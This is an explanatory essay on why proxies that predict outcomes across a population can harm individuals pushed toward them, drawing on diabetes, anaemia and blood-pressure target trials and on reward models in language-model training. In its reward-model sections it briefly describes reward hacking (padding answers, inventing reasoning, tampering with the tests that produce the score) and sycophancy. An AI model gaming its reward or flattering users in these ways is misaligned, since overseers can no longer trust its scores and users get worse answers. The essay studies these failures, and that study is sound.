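# Proxies that hold across a population but harm individuals optimized toward them

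## Proxies, fixed targets and reward models

Doctors who treat type 2 diabetes rely largely on one blood test, glycated haemoglobin (HbA1c), which reflects a patient's average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. In *Association of glycaemia with macrovascular and microvascular complications of type 2 diabetes* (2000), an observational study at 23 UK hospital clinics, each percentage point lower in average HbA1c was associated with a 21% lower risk of diabetes-related death, and patients in the normal range, below 6%, had the lowest risk of complications. But in *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes*, Gerstein, Miller and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 10,251 high-risk patients to a target below 6.0% or a target of 7.0 to 7.9%, and 257 patients died in the group with the lower target, compared with 203 in the other.

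The trial did not refute the association, because the clinic data compare patients who happen to have different blood sugar levels, while the trial compared similar patients after doctors had treated them to reach different levels. Specialists still rely on the association. *Glycaemic control is still central in the hierarchy of priorities*, a review by eight diabetes experts, cites the same 21% figure.

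A *proxy* is a quantity that people measure in place of the *outcome* they care about. Here HbA1c is the proxy and survival is the outcome. The *unit* is the single case being optimized, which may be one patient, one chatbot user, or one prompt (the text a person gives a language model).

In medicine, a proxy that replaces a clinical outcome is called a *surrogate*. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's glossary, the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), defines a surrogate endpoint as one that trials use instead of directly measuring patients' survival, symptoms or ability to function. It counts a surrogate as validated only if clinical data give strong evidence that an *effect on* the surrogate predicts a specific benefit, which is a much stricter requirement than correlation. *The idolatry of the surrogate* (Yudkin, Lipska and Montori, 2011) cites diabetes drugs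 that lower HbA1c but raise the risk of cardiovascular events, a pattern statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

*Treat-to-target* adds a rule for the individual patient. *Treat-to-Target in Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* describes the procedure. The doctor picks a target value and a way to measure it, starts treatment, measures again at a preset time, and changes the treatment if the patient has missed the target. The doctor may prescribe a new drug, raise the dose or recommend lifestyle changes. Doctors use this approach for blood pressure, uric acid and cholesterol as well as blood sugar.

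### Goodhart's law and a narrower claim

In its popular wording, Goodhart's law is that once a measure becomes a target, it "ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975, saying that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the rewording and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

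The law covers several mechanisms. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had distinguished the year before:

- *Regressional*: the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so whoever selects on it partly selects error. A basketball team that drafts on height alone gets tall players, some of whom cannot play.
- *Extremal*: optimization pushes the proxy outside the range in which anyone observed the correlation.
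- *Causal*: proxy and goal share a cause, and raising the proxy does nothing for the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, length predicts quality, but selecting for length may yield only longer answers.
- *Adversarial*: an agent under evaluation manipulates the proxy.

How much harm comes from optimizing a proxy depends on how its errors are distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure as $M = G + \xi$, the goal plus a discrepancy, and model optimization as keeping only the top share $\alpha$ of options ranked by $M$. If the goal and discrepancy are independent and normally distributed, the correlation between $M$ and $G$ among the remaining options falls to zero extremely slowly as $\alpha$ shrinks. If the discrepancy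 has a thicker tail than the goal, such as a power law, a very high $M$ mostly reflects a very large error, and the correlation among the top options can turn negative. For such cases, they suggest a rough limit on how selective to be, which is about the top half of options when the overall correlation between measure and goal is 0.9 and the top 14% when it is 0.99.

However, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that when the goal and the error are normally distributed, the average goal can keep rising even as its correlation with the proxy goes to zero. They call this case benign. If the goal also varies independently of the error and has three times its variance, each further point on the proxy raises the goal by about three quarters of a point on average.

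These results concern a whole pool of options and its average. The problem in the diabetes case is narrower. A proxy can remain a good guide across a population, and even be worth pursuing on average, while pushing individuals toward a high score or a set value harms some of them. A check on the average would miss this harm. Goodhart's law does not require the proxy to remain a good guide across the population.

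### Between units and within one unit

Suppose a developer has three prompts, two candidate answers to each, and an automatic score meant to track quality. The numbers are invented.

| Prompt | Answer | Score (proxy) | Quality (outcome) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Easy | B | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Medium | A | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Medium | B | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Hard | A | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Hard | B | 0.2 | 0.3 |

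Across all six answers, the correlation between score and quality is 0.92, but on every prompt the answer with the higher score is the worse one. A developer who returns the top-scoring answer each time gets an average quality of 0.50, compared with 0.55 from picking at random.

The *between-unit association* is how closely units' average proxy scores track their average outcomes. Here it is perfect, because easy prompts get high scores and good answers. The *within-unit association* is how closely the proxy tracks the outcome among the options open to one unit, and here it is perfectly reversed. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) separates the two by splitting each score into the mean for its prompt and a remainder specific to the answer. The mean is the same for every answer to a prompt, so choosing among those answers depends only on the remainder.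 Real scores are rarely as extreme as the invented ones, but on 5,000 real prompts Landesberg found a weaker correlation within prompts (0.27) than overall (0.47).

The clinic figures on HbA1c also compare different units, but a patient's doctor needs to know how each available treatment would affect that particular patient. Those treatments have effects beyond changing HbA1c.

*Optimization pressure* is how hard a process selects or trains for a higher proxy value, and it corresponds to dose in medicine. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model, the pressure rises as the share of surviving options shrinks; in a clinic, it rises with each added drug. Because the same dose brings different patients to different proxy values, bringing every patient to a fixed target requires different doses. The largest doses go to *non-responders*, the units whose proxy moves little for a given amount of treatment or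 optimization.

### How reward models work

For language models, the proxy is often another model. Developers cannot write down a formula for a helpful answer, but people can usually tell which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback turns those preferences into a training signal. In the basic recipe, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human comparisons of its answers, and fit a reward model to those comparisons. They then train the language model to score highly on the reward model.

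*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 people in 75 countries. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. A *reward model* learns from many such comparisons to score answers as people would. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, $r(x, y)$, for answer $y$ to prompt $x$.

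The standard way to connect scores with choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. The probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible, which raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

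This formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. As Lambert notes, adding a constant to every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, because each comparison is between answers to the same prompt. Answers to different prompts may therefore not be equally good even if both score 3, which matters when setting a single target score for all prompts.

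Developers use the scores in two main ways. In *best-of-n*, the language model samples $n$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The language model doesn't change. The optimization pressure grows with $n$, from none at $n = 1$ to a good deal at $n = 1{,}000$.

In reinforcement learning, the scores change the language model. It generates answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. Unchecked, this can drive the model toward odd text that happens to score well, so developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training then maximizes the average of

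$$r(x,y) - \tau \, D_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's distribution of answers has moved from the old one, and $\tau$ sets the price of moving. Researchers often treat that distance as the dose. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning typically covers much more of it than best-of-n does.

When a language model is optimized too strongly against a reward model, its reward keeps rising while its real quality improves, levels off and then declines. Researchers call this over-optimization. Lambert recounts a 2022 experiment in which researchers split a preference dataset in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They trained a language model against one reward model and used the other as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model's score no longer came with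 gains on the second's.

Liu and colleagues point out that a reward model can predict observed comparisons well on average and still fail on the answer that optimization picks, because a search for the highest score is also a search for answers that the model scores too highly. A larger $n$ makes such answers easier to find. *Reward hacking* means raising the score without improving the outcome, or while making it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys forms of it that include padding answers, inventing a chain of reasoning, and tampering with the tests that produce the score.

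### One prompt, one user, one group

The diabetes problem has possible counterparts in three AI settings, and the evidence differs between them.

When the unit is a prompt, the proxy is the reward model's score and the outcome may be whether the answer is correct. Best-of-n sampling selects the highest-scoring response to each prompt separately, while reinforcement learning optimizes the average score over prompts by updating parameters that all of them share.

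In *personalization*, the unit is a single user, and developers adapt a model's answers to that person through training, a profile or stored conversations. The proxy is usually the user's approval, and the outcome is their lasting benefit. The obvious worry is *sycophancy*, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Lambert observes that preference data can reinforce sycophancy by overweighting supportive or confident answers relative to accurate ones.

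One reward model may not serve groups that want different things. The formula above assumes that everyone who compares answers has the same preferences. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring real differences can bias the reward estimates and produce models that fit their intended population poorly. A proxy has *subgroup validity* for a group if it ranks options correctly for that group, not only on average.

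### No gain, harm to some, harm on average

In all three settings, "the proxy failed" can mean different things, and each needs a comparison with what the unit would otherwise have received. In an example from Landesberg, four answers to a prompt have true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Picking an answer at random gives an expected quality of about 0.74, and picking the best gives 0.90.

If the scoring model ties all four, selection is random and the average result stays at 0.74. This is *no gain*, but nobody is worse off. If the scoring model consistently ranks the 0.68 answer first, selection harms this prompt. Picking the second-best answer, at 0.70, also harms it, because one very good candidate pulls up the random average. Whether selection also does harm on average depends on all the other prompts. If it raises quality by 0.10 on seventy prompts and lowers it by 0.10 on thirty,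 the average rises by 0.04. That is *harm to some*, and a developer who looks only at the average will report an improvement. *Harm on average* requires the losses to outweigh the gains over the whole population. A gain smaller than perfect selection would have achieved is a weak benefit and fits none of these categories.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw part of this distinction. They call Goodhart's law weak if over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal and strong if it is harmful. They define both by what happens across the pool of top-scoring options, so a minority that loses while the average improves would not show up in either.

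In medicine, harm to some patients is also the hardest of these to prove. The 257 deaths against 203 are evidence of average harm in the trial's population, but they do not identify which patients the lower target killed, because no patient can be observed under both treatments. Harm to a particular prompt is easier to prove, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without selection, hundreds of times if necessary, and measure the effect directly.

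## Clinical trials of fixed treatment targets

The diabetes trial in which more patients died under the lower target has prompted the suspicion that the harm fell mainly on people whose blood sugar hardly responded, because their doctors kept adding drugs to reach the target. Trials in anaemia have prompted the same suspicion. These trials are strong evidence that an ambitious target can harm patients on average, but much weaker evidence about which patients it harmed, because patients were randomly assigned to targets while their doctors chose the doses.

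### ACCORD

The diabetes trial is ACCORD (Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes). Its target, HbA1c, is the percentage of haemoglobin (the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells) that has glucose attached. Glucose attaches slowly and the cells live for about three months, so one blood test reflects blood sugar over months. Observational studies cited by Gerstein and colleagues had linked each extra percentage point of HbA1c to 18% more cardiovascular events and 12 to 14% more deaths, and guidelines already recommended near-normal levels for some patients. But no trial had been large enough to settle whether lowering HbA1c prevented heart attacks, strokes or deaths.

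ACCORD's 10,251 patients came from 77 clinics in the United States and Canada. Their average age was 62, their median HbA1c was 8.1%, and all had cardiovascular disease or a high risk of it. The intensive group had the lower HbA1c target, below 6.0%, which was roughly the level of an adult without diabetes. Doctors could prescribe any glucose-lowering drug on the market to either group. They saw the intensive group monthly at first and then every two months, and the standard group every four months. They changed drugs or doses 4.4 times a year in the intensive group, compared with 2.0 in the standard group.

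After a year, the median HbA1c was 6.4% in the intensive group and 7.5% in the standard group. The intensive strategy had lowered this proxy substantially, although about three quarters of the intensive group were still above their target.

Over an average of 3.5 years, 257 patients (5.0%) died in the intensive group and 203 (4.0%) in the standard group, a hazard ratio of 1.22. The *hazard* is the rate at which an event, here death, happens among people who have not yet had it, and the *hazard ratio* divides the intensive group's rate by the standard group's. A ratio of 1.22 means the rate was 22% higher in the intensive group. The 95% confidence interval, the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 1.01 to 1.46. The lower target caused one extra death for every 95 patients treated for 3.5 years. An independent safety committee recommended ending the intensive treatment,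 and in February 2008, 17 months ahead of schedule, the trial moved those patients to the standard target.

Nonfatal heart attacks were less common in the intensive group (3.6% against 4.6%), but deaths from cardiovascular causes were more common (2.6% against 1.8%). The trial's main outcome, which combined these two with nonfatal strokes, did not differ significantly between the groups (352 patients against 371). If the trial had counted only nonfatal heart attacks, the lower target would have appeared better.

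The mortality result has weaknesses. The confidence interval barely excludes 1, death from any cause was a secondary outcome, and the reported significance levels do not account for the committee's repeated looks at the data. *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* followed 8,601 of the participants for a median of 8.8 years from randomization and found no long-term effect on death from any cause, though the hazard of cardiovascular death was still 20% higher in the group originally assigned the lower target. Still, the excess in deaths was large enough, and the trial well enough run, that harm from this strategy in these patients is the most likely explanation.

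The trial randomly assigned patients to a whole treatment strategy, and Gerstein and colleagues list the parts of it that might have been responsible: the level patients reached, the size of the drop, its speed (1.4 points in the first four months, against 0.6 in the standard group), the drugs and their interactions at high doses, and hypoglycaemia, meaning dangerously low blood sugar. Hypoglycaemia that needed medical help occurred at a rate of 3.1% a year in the intensive group and 1.0% in the standard group. After three years, the intensive group had gained an average of 3.5 kg, compared with 0.4 kg in the standard group.

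There is little direct evidence linking the trial's extra deaths to hypoglycaemia, the most obvious possible cause. *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk*, a recent review, describes the trial's harms as related to hypoglycaemia, but the trial's reviewers classified only one death in each group as probably related to it. Early exploratory analyses of hypoglycaemia, weight change and individual drugs did not explain the extra deaths. According to NIH's *For Safety, NHLBI Changes Intensive Blood Sugar Treatment Strategy in Clinical Trial* (2008), investigators looked specifically at rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug under suspicion at the time, and found no link.

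A low HbA1c does not seem to have been lethal in itself. *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* compares ACCORD with ADVANCE, a trial of 11,140 patients whose intensively treated group also reached a median HbA1c of 6.4%. Deaths in that group were 7% lower than in its comparison group, a difference well within chance. But ADVANCE's patients started at 7.2%, compared with 8.1% in ACCORD, so they needed a smaller reduction. Only 2.7% of ADVANCE's intensive group had severe hypoglycaemia, compared with 16.2% in ACCORD. The risk of death may depend more on how patients reached 6.4%, or on which patients doctors were trying to get there, than on the level itself.

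### Deaths among patients who missed the target

Riddle, Ambrosius and colleagues (2010), in *Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality*, found that the risk of death among intensively treated patients rose with their average HbA1c. If very low blood sugar had caused the extra deaths, one would expect them to cluster among the patients with the lowest HbA1c. The researchers averaged each patient's four-monthly readings and adjusted for the patient's condition at the start, features of the clinic, severe hypoglycaemia and weight change. In the intensive group, each extra point of average HbA1c went with a 66% higher hazard of death (95% confidence interval 46% to 89%). In the standard group the hazard was 14% higher per point, and the confidence interval included no effect.

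When the two groups were compared at the same average HbA1c, the intensive strategy appeared more dangerous than the standard one only above 7%. The intensive group was often in that range, with an average HbA1c of 7% or higher at 40.5% of visits. Intensively treated patients whose HbA1c fell by a moderate or large amount in the first year had about the same risk as patients in the standard group, while those whose HbA1c barely fell seemed to do worse.

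Kalvaitis, in a news report on the analysis, quotes an accompanying editorial by the physician Edward Boyko, who proposed investigating whether continuing intensive treatment does more harm than good when a patient's glucose control does not improve. The data fit this non-responder hypothesis. Patients who do not respond get the most drugs, with their side effects but little of the intended benefit.

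Chance did not decide who ended up above 7%. In the intensive group, an average above 7% meant that a patient had missed the target despite repeated changes of treatment. In the standard group, it meant that treatment was going to plan, and nine visits in ten were in that range. An invented example shows how misleading the comparison can be. Each group has 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are resistant to treatment and also sicker. Intensive treatment adds exactly one percentage point to every patient's risk of death.

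| Patients | Number in each group | Deaths, standard target | Deaths, lower target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant | 200 | 20 (10%) | 22 (11%) |
| Others | 800 | 32 (4%) | 40 (5%) |
| All | 1,000 | 52 (5.2%) | 62 (6.2%) |

Suppose that everyone under the standard target stays above an HbA1c of 7%, and that under the lower target only the resistant patients do. Among intensively treated patients, 11% of those above 7% died and 5% of those below it, compared with 5.2% of the standard group. Eight of the ten extra deaths were among patients who reached the lower target, but sorting patients by HbA1c makes the harm appear confined to those who missed it.

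Riddle and colleagues did much better than this crude comparison because they adjusted for many measured differences between patients. But they could not adjust for unrecorded differences, and resistance to treatment can be a sign of worse disease, missed doses or other problems. They ask for caution because they planned the analyses after treatment had begun and many events after randomization could have influenced the results.

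However, sickness cannot explain why the intensive group as a whole had more deaths. Randomization should have spread the sicker patients about evenly between the groups, so if the excess was not due to chance, something about the strategy caused it. It is still uncertain which patients died because of the strategy and how it caused their deaths.

### A reanalysis that finds protection

Shakiba, Nazemipour and colleagues (2023), in *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, reach a very different conclusion from the same data. ACCORD's main analysis was by intention-to-treat, which compares patients by the target they were randomly assigned, regardless of the treatment they later took. Shakiba and colleagues wanted to estimate the effect of the treatment patients actually received. Ordinary statistical adjustment works poorly for this because HbA1c at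 one visit both results from earlier treatment and influences the next prescription.

They used a method called G-estimation. It begins with a guess at the effect of treatment, $\varphi$, and uses the guess to work out how long each patient would have survived without intensive treatment:

$$T_0 = \sum_k e^{\varphi A_k}\,\Delta t_k.$$

Here $\Delta t_k$ is the time between visits, and $A_k$ is 1 if the patient was on intensive treatment in that interval and 0 otherwise, so each month on intensive treatment counts as $e^{\varphi}$ months without it. The analyst tests whether these calculated survival times predict who received intensive treatment at each visit, among patients with the same recorded history. If treatment was as good as random among such patients, the correct $\varphi$ leaves no such relationship, so the analyst adjusts $\varphi$ until the relationship disappears. The estimated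 hazard ratio for death was 0.64 (0.39 to 0.92), a 36% reduction. A conventional analysis of the same data, adjusted only for patients' condition at the start, gave 1.17.

This does not overturn the trial, because the reanalysis changed what "intensive" means. Shakiba and colleagues counted a patient as intensively treated at any visit where the patient was taking two or more glucose-lowering drugs, and as receiving standard treatment with one drug or none. But patients in ACCORD's standard group could take several drugs, and many needed them to keep their HbA1c below 8%. The new definition therefore classed 66.4% of the standard group's visits as departures from the assigned treatment, even when doctor and patient were following the protocol exactly. For example, a patient taking two drugs with an HbA1c of 7.5% was on the standard target but counted as intensively treated.

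The 0.64 therefore compares taking more drugs with taking fewer, not a target below 6.0% with a target of 7.0 to 7.9%. It also depends on the records containing every important reason for a change of drugs. If doctors tended to simplify treatment for patients whose health was failing, and the data did not fully capture this, taking fewer drugs would appear to increase the risk of death. The reanalysis is at most weak evidence against the idea that the drugs themselves were toxic.

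### Haemoglobin targets in kidney disease

Damaged kidneys make too little erythropoietin, the hormone that prompts the body to produce red blood cells, so many patients with chronic kidney disease become anaemic. Doctors can replace the hormone with drugs such as epoetin alfa and darbepoetin alfa, and adjust the dose according to the total amount of haemoglobin in the blood, measured in grams per decilitre (g/dL).

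Here too, observational evidence linked haemoglobin above 12 g/dL to fewer cardiovascular complications and deaths, and a US guideline panel had raised the top of its recommended range from 12 to 13. *Correction of Anemia with Epoetin Alfa in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Singh, Szczech and colleagues, 2006) reports the CHOIR trial, which set out to confirm the benefit. The trial enrolled 1,432 patients not on dialysis at 130 US sites and randomly assigned them to a target of 13.5 or 11.3 g/dL. According to the *Supplementary Appendix* (Singh, Szczech and Tang, 2006), every patient received 10,000 units of epoetin alfa a week for the first three weeks, regardless of weight or haemoglobin. An algorithm then raised or lowered the dose to reach the target, up to a maximum of 20,000 units.

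Patients with the higher target received an average of 11,215 units of the drug a week, compared with 6,276 in the other group. Their haemoglobin averaged only 12.6 g/dL, below the target of 13.5. In the higher-target group, 125 patients died, had a heart attack or stroke, or went into hospital with heart failure, compared with 97 in the other group. The hazard ratio was 1.34 (1.03 to 1.74). Quality of life, which might have justified some added risk, improved about equally in both groups.

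CHOIR is a less solid trial than ACCORD. Patients and doctors knew the assigned target, 38% of the patients left early without having had one of these events, and Singh and colleagues found no significant difference in any of the four kinds of event counted separately. The safety board stopped the trial mainly because it had less than a 5% chance of showing a benefit. *An Update on the Controversies in Anemia Management in Chronic Kidney Disease* (Teehan and Benz, 2011) compares CHOIR with CREATE, a trial of 603 patients with similar targets. In CREATE, the higher-target group had 58 cardiovascular events and the lower-target group had 47, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The higher-target group also started dialysis earlier, but had better general health and physical function.

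The largest of the three was TREAT, the Trial to Reduce Cardiovascular Events with Aranesp Therapy (Aranesp is a brand of darbepoetin alfa). Pfeffer, Burdmann and colleagues (2009) reported it in *A Trial of Darbepoetin Alfa in Type 2 Diabetes*. It compared treatment to a haemoglobin target with a placebo, rather than comparing the usual two targets. Of 4,038 patients with diabetes, kidney disease and anaemia, 2,012 received darbepoetin with a target haemoglobin of about 13 g/dL. The rest received a placebo, with darbepoetin as a rescue if their haemoglobin fell below 9 g/dL.

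Teehan and Benz report that 31.4% of the darbepoetin group and 29.7% of the placebo group died or had a cardiovascular event, not a significant difference. But strokes nearly doubled, from 2.6% to 5.0% (hazard ratio 1.92, 1.38 to 2.68). HealthDay's *Benefits, Risks of Darbepoetin Alfa in Diabetes Assessed* gives the counts as 101 strokes with darbepoetin and 53 with placebo. Because the hazard ratio's interval is so far from 1, the increase in strokes is the best-established harm in any of these trials. Fewer patients on darbepoetin needed transfusions (14.8% against 24.5%), and the group reported a modest improvement in fatigue.

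### Too much drug, or sicker patients?

CHOIR's patients all began on the same dose, but their doses diverged as doctors pursued the hemoglobin targets. Szczech, Barnhart and colleagues (2008) therefore reanalyzed the data in *Secondary analysis of the choir trial epoetin-α dose and achieved hemoglobin outcomes* to test whether the dose had caused the harm. They looked at patients' doses and hemoglobin levels after four months. More patients in the higher-target group had missed their target and needed high doses. Missing the target and taking a high dose were each associated with more deaths and cardiovascular events, and the association with high doses remained after statistical adjustment. Among patients who reached their assigned target, they detected no added risk from the higher target.

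That last finding is less reassuring than it sounds because it has the same flaw as sorting ACCORD's patients by HbA1c. Reaching 13.5 is harder than reaching 11.3, so the patients who managed it were probably healthier to begin with, and their good health could conceal harm from the treatment. The adjusted models also did not indicate that the dose was how the higher target caused harm.

McCullough, Barnhart and colleagues (2013), in *Cardiovascular toxicity of epoetin-alfa in patients with chronic kidney disease*, are much more confident that the dose caused the harm. They grouped 1,244 CHOIR patients by average weekly dose and by haemoglobin at four months. Patients on more than 10,095 units a week, whatever their haemoglobin, had 2.5 to 3.6 times the risk of patients with a middling haemoglobin and a low dose. Each additional 1,000 units was associated with a 6.7% higher risk after adjustment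 for age, earlier heart failure and stroke, and several other factors.

If high doses are associated with greater risk at every haemoglobin level, then the haemoglobin level is probably not what does the harm. The further conclusion that high doses are toxic is less convincing. A patient who needed 15,000 units to reach a haemoglobin of 12 at four months, when another needed only 5,000, may have inflammation or heart disease that blunts the response to the drug and would have shortened the patient's life anyway.

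TREAT allowed a somewhat cleaner comparison, which Scott Solomon, a cardiologist at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, and colleagues published in 2010. They identified poor responders before the long series of dose adjustments by measuring how much each patient's haemoglobin rose after the first two doses of darbepoetin. The quarter of patients with the smallest rise had the highest risk of death or cardiovascular events and went on to receive the highest doses. According to the hospital's summary, Solomon attributed the added risk to responsiveness to the drug, not to the target level as such, but said his team could not tell whether these patients did worse because they were sicker, because they got more of the drug, or both.

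The letters that followed are mostly about this question. Schnuelle, Benck and Kraemer (2011), in *Erythropoietin in Kidney Disease and Type 2 Diabetes*, asked whether the poor responders had hidden bleeding or tumours, and why they had not received more intravenous iron, since the body needs iron to make haemoglobin. In the same exchange, Francesco Locatelli and two colleagues argued that illness was a better explanation than dose. The two groups' doses overlapped a lot, with medians only 65 micrograms apart, while the poor responders had started the trial with more cardiovascular disease and higher levels of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation.

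Solomon and two co-authors replied with figures that ruled out some of the simpler explanations. Serious gastrointestinal bleeding occurred in 1.5% of poor responders and 2.0% of the others, new cancers were about equally common, and both groups had received similar amounts of iron. They accepted that they could not separate the effects of intrinsic disease from those of higher doses. They added that neither a patient's initial response nor the haemoglobin level before a stroke predicted the extra strokes on darbepoetin.

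This is a serious problem for the non-responder hypothesis as a general account of TREAT, because the one clear harm that randomization established was not concentrated among non-responders. They did worse on the combined outcome of death and cardiovascular events, which did not differ significantly between darbepoetin and placebo overall. That overall result could still include a harm confined to the least responsive quarter of patients. If the whole gap of 1.7 percentage points came from that quarter, their risk would have risen by nearly seven points. But they can't be compared with matching placebo patients, because nobody can know which people on placebo would have responded poorly.

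A direct test would identify non-responders and randomly assign them to a higher dose or an unchanged one. Saglimbene, Palmer and colleagues (2017) tried something close to this in *Low versus high dose erythropoiesis-stimulating agents in hemodialysis patients with anemia*, randomly assigning dialysis patients in Italy to a fixed weekly dose of 4,000 or 18,000 units of epoetin, regardless of response. For safety, doctors were to change the dose by a quarter whenever haemoglobin left the range of 9.5 to 12.5 g/dL.

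That exception largely defeated the experiment. After a year the average doses had converged to 8,770 and 10,337 units, mean haemoglobin was 11.2 g/dL in both groups, and only 147 patients were still on their assigned dose. Recruitment was also slow, partly because official advice became more cautious during the trial, and it stopped at 656 of a planned 2,104 patients. The hazard ratio for death or a cardiovascular event on the low dose was 0.95, with an interval from 0.66 to 1.37, which is compatible with anything from a large benefit to a large harm. Saglimbene and colleagues concluded that haemoglobin targets may be so entrenched in kidney medicine that dose trials are no longer feasible.

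### Lower blood pressure targets

Blood pressure is also a proxy that doctors treat to a target, and two trials found fewer major cardiovascular events with a lower target. SPRINT, the Systolic Blood Pressure Intervention Trial (2015), randomly assigned 9,361 American adults at high cardiovascular risk, none with diabetes, to a systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) below 120 or below 140 mm Hg. The investigators stopped the comparison early because patients assigned to the lower target were doing so much better. Major cardiovascular events had occurred in 243 patients in the lower-target group and 319 in the other (hazard ratio 0.75), and deaths from any cause were about a quarter lower. BPROAD, the Blood Pressure Control Target in Diabetes trial (2024), tested the same two targets in 12,821 people with type 2 diabetes in China. It recorded 393 events with the lower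 target and 492 with the higher (hazard ratio 0.79), but no clear difference in deaths.

SPRINT and BPROAD used much the same method as ACCORD and CHOIR. Doctors in SPRINT added drugs until patients reached the target, and the intensive group took an average of 2.8 blood pressure drugs, compared with 1.8 in the standard group. Average systolic pressure in the intensive groups of both SPRINT and BPROAD was about 121 or 122, so many patients must have missed the target despite the extra drugs. Both trials therefore had resistant patients and escalating treatment, yet the average patient still benefited. This suggests that a fixed target and a rule for escalating treatment were not enough to cause the harm in ACCORD and CHOIR. Diabetes cannot be the whole explanation either, because the patients in BPROAD had diabetes too.

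The most plausible difference is in how the treatment affects the outcome. By the time of SPRINT, many randomized trials had shown that lowering blood pressure with the main classes of drug prevented strokes and heart attacks. Doctors had much less evidence of this kind for the other two proxies. ACCORD was the first adequately powered test of whether near-normal blood sugar prevents cardiovascular events, and Teehan and Benz note that erythropoietin drugs came into wide use before anyone knew which haemoglobin level was best for the heart.

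The choice of patients may also have mattered. SPRINT excluded people whose systolic pressure was below 110 on standing, including some of those most likely to faint with more treatment. ACCORD similarly excluded people with frequent or recent serious hypoglycaemia, but severe episodes were still common.

ACCORD also complicates the contrast, because 4,733 of its participants were in a blood pressure comparison with the same two targets as SPRINT. *Significantly Increased Risk of All-Cause Mortality Among Type 2 Diabetes Patients*, a later analysis of the trial's data, notes that intensive blood pressure control there did not reduce cardiovascular disease. The simpler explanation is that the comparison was too small to detect a benefit, although the result seemed for a while to suggest that lower targets do not help people with diabetes. The hazard ratio was 0.88, with an interval from 0.73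 to 1.06, which includes the 0.79 found in BPROAD, a trial more than twice as large.

No trial has varied the drugs, the patients and the proxy one at a time, so these explanations are inferences from comparing trials. The lower blood pressure target still harmed some patients. In SPRINT, 4.1% of the intensive group had serious acute kidney injury or kidney failure, compared with 2.5% of the standard group. Low blood pressure and fainting were also more common in the intensive group.

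## Why a valid population proxy can mislead for an individual

In ACCORD, patients with lower blood sugar tended to live longer. Intensive treatment lowered blood sugar, but more patients died on it than on standard treatment. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, defined the general pattern as the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. All three effects are averages over a population. ACCORD strictly fits the definition only if lower blood sugar itself lengthens life, rather than merely being associated with something else that does.

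Drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats are a clearer case. Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017), in *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, cite an estimate that one of them, Tambocor, reduced irregular heartbeats but caused more than 50,000 deaths. Chen and colleagues point out that a doctor can know the direction of a treatment's effect on a surrogate, and of the surrogate's effect on the outcome, without being able to infer the direction of the treatment's overall effect.

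### How a better surrogate can come with a worse outcome

In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele showed that the surrogate paradox requires at least one of three things: a harmful effect of treatment that bypasses the surrogate, confounding between the surrogate and the outcome, or a treatment that changes the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it.

Oncologists may judge chemotherapy by whether the cancer has progressed after six months, but the drugs can also shorten life by damaging the heart or kidneys, which this proxy does not measure. A treatment can do net harm even while improving a proxy that correlates perfectly with the outcome. Suppose every untreated patient's risk of death, in percentage points, is 5 plus the value of some proxy, and every treated patient's risk is 8 plus the proxy. Within each group the proxy predicts risk exactly, but a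 treatment that lowers the proxy by 2 raises the risk by 1 percentage point. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) uses graphs to examine this extreme case, because some medical researchers believe that a high correlation guarantees that the proxy will correctly show whether a treatment helps or harms.

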